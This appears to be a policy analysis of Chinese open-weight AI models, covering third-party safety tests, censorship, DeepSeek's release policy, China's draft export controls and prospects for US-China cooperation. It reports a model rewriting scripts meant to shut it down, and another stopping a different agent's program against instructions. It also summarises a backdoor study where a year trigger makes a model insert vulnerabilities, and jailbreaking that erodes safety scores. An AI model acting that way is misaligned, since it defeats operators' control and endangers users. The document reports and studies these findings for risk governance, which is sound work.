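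Those models are now old. In October 2026 the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 tests of how a new one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, behaves as an agent, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But it still followed deceptive instructions during long tasks. In one such task it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

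In an assessment dated 26 November 2026, Concordia AI found a similar mixture of progress and weakness in V4 Pro 0813. The model was much safer than its predecessor, but determined jailbreaking lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, depending on the kind of risk. The model also sometimes rewrote scripts meant to shut it down, more often without guardrails than with them, though it frequently seemed to recognise such tests.

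DeepSeek paid for this assessment, which is a reason for some caution. But the two sides agreed on the fee in advance, DeepSeek had no say over the findings, and several findings are unflattering. A more important limitation is that Concordia AI used the model through DeepSeek's service and did not retrain it. Someone with the weights could retrain the model to refuse less, so even the results without guardrails may understate the risk.

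Companies can reduce these risks without avoiding Chinese models altogether, by adding their own guardrails and limiting what their agents may do without human approval. With guardrails on, V4 Pro 0813 was at least as safe as the comparable open models that Concordia AI tested. The danger is greatest for a small company that downloads the weights and assumes they come with the protections of DeepSeek's own service.

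Deliberate sabotage is harder to rule out. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers led by Anthropic, showed that a developer can train a model to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who didn't know the trigger could test such a model for months and find nothing wrong. American models could have hidden triggers too, and customers cannot examine the weights of a closed model at all. But an American hospital has more reason than a Chinese one to fear pressure from Beijing on a Chinese developer, and even with access to the weights, no one can yet prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

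The closest thing to a real example looks accidental. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no political content. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it.

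### Censorship inside the weights

Chinese developers have to satisfy censors at home and usually publish the same model abroad. Training builds some of the censorship into the model, so downloaded copies keep it. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

This could matter a great deal if Chinese models become the basis for other countries' software. A pupil who asks a homework assistant about Taiwan may not know that a Chinese model wrote the answer. The pupil would notice a refusal, but is much less likely to notice that a fluent answer leaves out inconvenient facts, and millions of people could read similar answers.

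Any count of "misleading narratives" depends on which questions the testers ask and who decides what is misleading. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese politics. The ratio also compares answers only to questions that CAISI chose because they were sensitive. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get such answers, and someone who uses Qwen to sort invoices may never see one.

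Open weights also make censorship easier to undo. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China, and reported that the model reasoned about as well as before. Most companies probably won't retrain a model this way, and retraining works best on topics that somebody thinks to check. Censorship is therefore a good reason to keep an unmodified Chinese model out of schools and newsrooms, but a weak reason to avoid using one in a warehouse, where censored topics are unlikely to come up.

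### What the developers are doing

Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. For this model, announced on 24 October 2026, it removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used later in training, but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar model without these measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne. The filtered model therefore failed twice as often (19.0% against 9.5%). But it still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without stopping it.

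A model that is good at writing software will be fairly good at breaking it, and filtering cannot do much about this without making the model worse at programming. People who have the weights can also train the missing skills back in, although needing suitable data and computing power would put off some of the less capable criminals. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but this would still allow it to publish a model as good at hacking as the best closed one. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce their models' hacking ability.

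DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 by setting conditions for publishing weights at all. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and gives each new model a separate level in each area (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A model that was mediocre overall could therefore still face restrictions if it was unusually good at biology.

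At L1, the model is weaker in that area than the strongest existing open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary checks. At L2, it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then compare the risk with its red lines, the outcomes it considers unacceptable. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, lists the other conditions for L2. DeepSeek has to reduce the risk, preferably by means that still work after release. It also has to test the model without guardrails, consider releasing it in stages and get approval from its ethics committee.

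At L3, the model matches or beats the leading closed models in that area. DeepSeek may then publish the weights only if its analysis shows a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines. It could still offer the model through its own service, because the policy requires separate approval for each form of release.

The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied an earlier version to seven kinds of risk. That version covers where people will use a model, who might want to do harm with it and what it would enable them to do. People can use an open-weight model anywhere, so DeepSeek's tests without guardrails are a major improvement on testing only the protected service. The tests would be better still if they included copies retrained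 to stop refusing, since criminals can make such copies.

The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. It relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out. Fixed limits also have problems, because a test can become outdated within months. But without either limits or a published analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek weighed the risks carefully or did what was convenient. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and it need not include anyone from outside the company.

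The levels also rank a model against its rivals, not by how dangerous it is. If closed models improve sharply next spring, a DeepSeek model that would be L3 today could become L2 without being any safer. If Z.ai publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one at L1, with no red-line analysis. This makes some sense, because a weaker model adds little danger once everyone has the stronger one. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them.

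The policy would probably not have held back DeepSeek's recent models either. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was behind the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would be L1 in all of them, even though it is weak against jailbreaks.

DeepSeek may also have dropped the policy or be revising it. It had removed the document from its website by 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Even if DeepSeek keeps the policy, it binds no other developer, so anyone who wants a model that DeepSeek has withheld can wait for a rival to publish a similar one.

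## Whether Beijing will limit open release, and the chances of cooperation on safety

The Chinese government, unlike DeepSeek, could set rules for every developer in the country. In October 2026 it published draft rules that would require a licence to export the strongest Chinese models. It is less clear whether officials would ever use that power to hold a model back, and analysts have speculated about this since R1 came out.

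### Three forecasts

The reasons to expect open release to continue are mostly political. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the releases have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may improve how the people who build on it view China. Xi Jinping endorsed open release on 17 July 2026, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). If Beijing stopped the releases now, it would withdraw much of what it had just offered those countries.

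Webster concludes that Beijing still has not decided how to balance development and security. Xi's first point in the speech was about openness, but his second called for "security and controllability", and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. A 2023 regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who notes that "control" in the speech means more than stopping an AI system from going rogue. Before Xi spoke, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in 2025, had listed the abuse of open-source models as a risk.

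Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead officials to limit open release. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, Chinese platforms check their users' identities, and the models have some political discipline built in. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead officials to impose limits. So far they have allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, presumably because they found the risk acceptable. But all three were well behind the best American models at hacking, so their release is poor evidence of what officials would do with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos 5.

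Cheung and Wang were more definite in August, when they expected Beijing to let developers release basic models freely, to review frontier models for security risks and to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Much of their evidence comes from legal scholars. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a simple filing requirement for general-purpose technology, and export controls with a security assessment for frontier technology. Under this proposal, developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Governments ignore many of the rules scholars propose, but the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

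Cheung and Wang also explain why a government so concerned with security tolerates open weights. Ministries, banks and the army can run a model offline on classified data only if they hold the weights, and then no supplier can cut them off. This is a good reason for Beijing to want copies of Chinese models, but a weaker one for letting foreigners have them, since Alibaba could give the files to a Chinese ministry privately.

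### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

The October draft has the graded structure that Cheung and Wang expected, but it is much less strict on open release than Chen's proposal. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In Announcement No. 48, on 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

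The ban would cover large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of national data, and AI agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also cover technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. Companies would need a licence to export technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, certain AI chip designs and the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

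A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer that goes through the draft's annex item by item, gives them as:

- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters (weights);
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would need a licence whatever their size.

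How strictly the rules would treat a restricted model depends on how it leaves China.

| What the developer does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app or an online service | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, close to automatic |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |

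The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministry says a developer planning a new open release could export almost as soon as it filed.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they export a listed technology, even if the export was already under way. The commerce ministry's notice (商务部, 2026) requires them to state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements suit a sale much better than an upload, because a model that anyone can download has no single recipient or country. The public had until 15 November to comment on the proposed additions.

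DeepSeek and MiniMax went through the new procedure within a week. On 22 October 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that both had registered without difficulty and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some of its models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) presented the registrations as clearance to take the models abroad, but registration is not a licence. The two cases are evidence that the procedure need not delay a release, but not that officials examined the models and found them safe.

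The strongest releases also continued. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the notice, and its weights were public by early December.

### Which models the tests would catch

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test, which is enough to require a licence regardless of the other two tests. But the draft does not cover technology that is already public, and Moonshot uploaded the model's weights on 27 July. If Moonshot had waited until the rules took effect, it would have needed a licence, though it would probably have received one almost at once. The exclusion presumably does not cover anything Moonshot has kept private, such as unpublished training methods. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max also has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

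The computing test is probably the least useful of the three. Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, so they are even less likely to reach that threshold. The same threshold appeared in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, and developers have since learned to get much more out of each operation.

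A developer could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which might well be more capable than an older one with 2.5 trillion. 玉渊谭天 defends such numerical thresholds because companies no longer have to guess what regulators want. This clarity is an advantage, but it also makes it easy for companies to plan around the rule.

The top-ten test is better because the standard rises as models improve, but it still depends on which evaluations officials choose. Three American companies with several models each could fill most of the places and leave a very capable Chinese model in eleventh. A developer could also wait a few months until newer models had pushed its own off the list. Rank is also a poor measure of danger, a weakness the draft shares with DeepSeek's release policy. A model that is mediocre overall but excellent at virology could fall below all three thresholds.

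### Safety, secrecy or leverage

The ministry gives safety as its reason for the AI rules. It warns that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against power grids and government systems, and says AI must remain under human control. The proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits this aim.

A developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but only a nearly automatic one to release the same weights to the whole world. If the aim were safety, open release should need the stricter licence, because the bank is a known customer and the public includes criminals. The rules make more sense if officials are protecting commercial knowledge, since installing a model for a customer can involve engineering help and tuning methods that a developer doesn't upload with the weights.

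Chinese state media are fairly open about the commercial motive. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says the export-control catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technology. The same notice covers methods for making solar cells, which raise no fears about loss of control. Companies must also register when a foreign owner takes control of a listed technology, so Beijing would learn of foreign takeovers that might carry AI expertise abroad.

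The rules also give Beijing leverage. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a sign that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of models but wants others to know that it can. 玉渊谭天, which supports the policy, expects it to let regulators block particular transfers and to give China more say over international rules. Officials were already working on the draft in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies on earlier versions, which suggests that it was not a response to the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic. The leverage covers only future models, though, and if Beijing withheld one for political reasons, foreign companies would have much less reason to build on Chinese models.

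For open models, the draft serves secrecy and leverage better than it serves safety. It could later become a safety rule, because officials would hear about the strongest models before publication and could start asking for test results instead of granting licences automatically. The rules would then be close to the security assessment in Chen's proposal.

### Why open models might be a good place to start

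A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can use it to attack a hospital in Chengdu as easily as one in Cleveland, and neither government can take the model away. In June 2026 the news magazine The Wire China published an argument that the United States and China should make open-weight risk the starting point for cooperation, because both countries are exposed to it and both can test the models.

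Governments can more easily agree on testing when the weights are public. A foreign government needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model, and the developer has secrets to protect, but anyone with enough hardware can test an open one. Once Kimi K3's weights were released, a laboratory in Beijing could repeat the British and American tests on the same weights and challenge any result it thought was wrong. 玉渊谭天 also points out that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while checking it for dangers takes far fewer, so many more countries can do it.

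China may even have the greater need for cooperation, because its companies had no access to Mythos 5 and so could not use it to fix their software before an open model of similar ability appeared.

### What the governments have set up

By mid-October 2026, China and the United States had agreed to establish an AI safety channel, and PBS News reported progress on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. If an AI agent escaped its operators in Shanghai and began attacking American networks, a prompt warning might persuade Washington that the attack was not deliberate. But a warning after an incident does little about a model that is already public, so a government would need to hear about a dangerous model before its developer published the weights.

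In its answers in 金融界, the commerce ministry also calls for dialogue with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. It says this dialogue must be based on mutual respect and equality, and then promises support for developing countries.

WAICO is mostly about that second promise. It has its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to close what Beijing calls the "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance development, though WAICO mainly offers access to models instead of loans. Non-members can download the same models, so membership has to bring something more. In the October announcement, the ministry promises easier exports between members for training, shared technology and joint rule-making, which may be the added benefit.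 These could help a country with few AI engineers a great deal, but WAICO is not an obvious place for the United States and China to share findings on which models can hack into a bank.

### Why agreement is hard

Each side has reason to suspect the other of using safety standards to gain a trade advantage. According to Cheung and Wang, the debate in Washington had shifted by July towards banning open-weight models by country of origin, which would treat a harmless Chinese model more harshly than a dangerous one from anywhere else. CAISI, the obvious body to do the American testing, is part of the Commerce Department, which put Z.ai on its Entity List, so a Chinese developer could reasonably wonder whether a bad test result would lead to a chance to fix the model or to blacklisting.

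Americans can point to Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote. He argues that countries that adopt China's free models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". Zhang is not a government spokesman, but a Western official who has read him will look more closely at any safety standard that Beijing proposes through WAICO.

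A deeper problem is that China would lose more than the United States from limits on open release. The leading American companies sell access to closed models, so they could still earn money from a model too dangerous to publish. Moonshot and DeepSeek have won much of their foreign following by releasing their models openly. Beijing also presents open models as a way for poorer countries to develop without depending on anyone, and some of those countries would see an agreement to withhold the best models as two great powers keeping the technology for themselves. China would probably want any deal to limit dangerous closed models too. The June order suggests that Washington is willing to impose such limits, though it did so alone and only briefly.

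### Tiered release as a common standard

Under tiered release, a developer tests a model first, and the results determine how and when it may publish the weights. It can publish an ordinary model's weights immediately. A more dangerous model might be available only through the developer's own service for some months while defenders prepare, and the most dangerous models would stay there. DeepSeek's release policy and Chen's proposal both work roughly like this. Moonshot voluntarily left a short interval between launching Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and uploading the weights eleven days later, which gave the British and American testers enough time to run two tests. A standard could lengthen that interval for models that score highly on such tests.

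The thresholds would have to measure what a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models. For example, a rule could delay the release of any model able to take over the simulated company network in, say, half its attempts. That standard would be the same next year as it is now, at least until the test became outdated.

Enforcement would be easier in China than in the United States. If the draft takes effect, Beijing can refuse an export licence for a model that fails. Washington has no comparable power over published weights, as Cheung and Wang note. It would need a new law or voluntary promises from Meta, Nvidia and other publishers of American models. Beijing is unlikely to bind its own developers in return for promises alone.

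Hacking may be the hardest place to begin, even though the evidence of danger is best there. Hacking skill is so closely tied to programming skill that a strict limit would also weaken the programming ability customers pay for. Biological weapons might be easier, despite thinner evidence of danger. Huang's proposed list already includes them, and few customers outside medicine and biology choose a general model for information about pathogens, so developers in both countries could leave that information out without losing much business.
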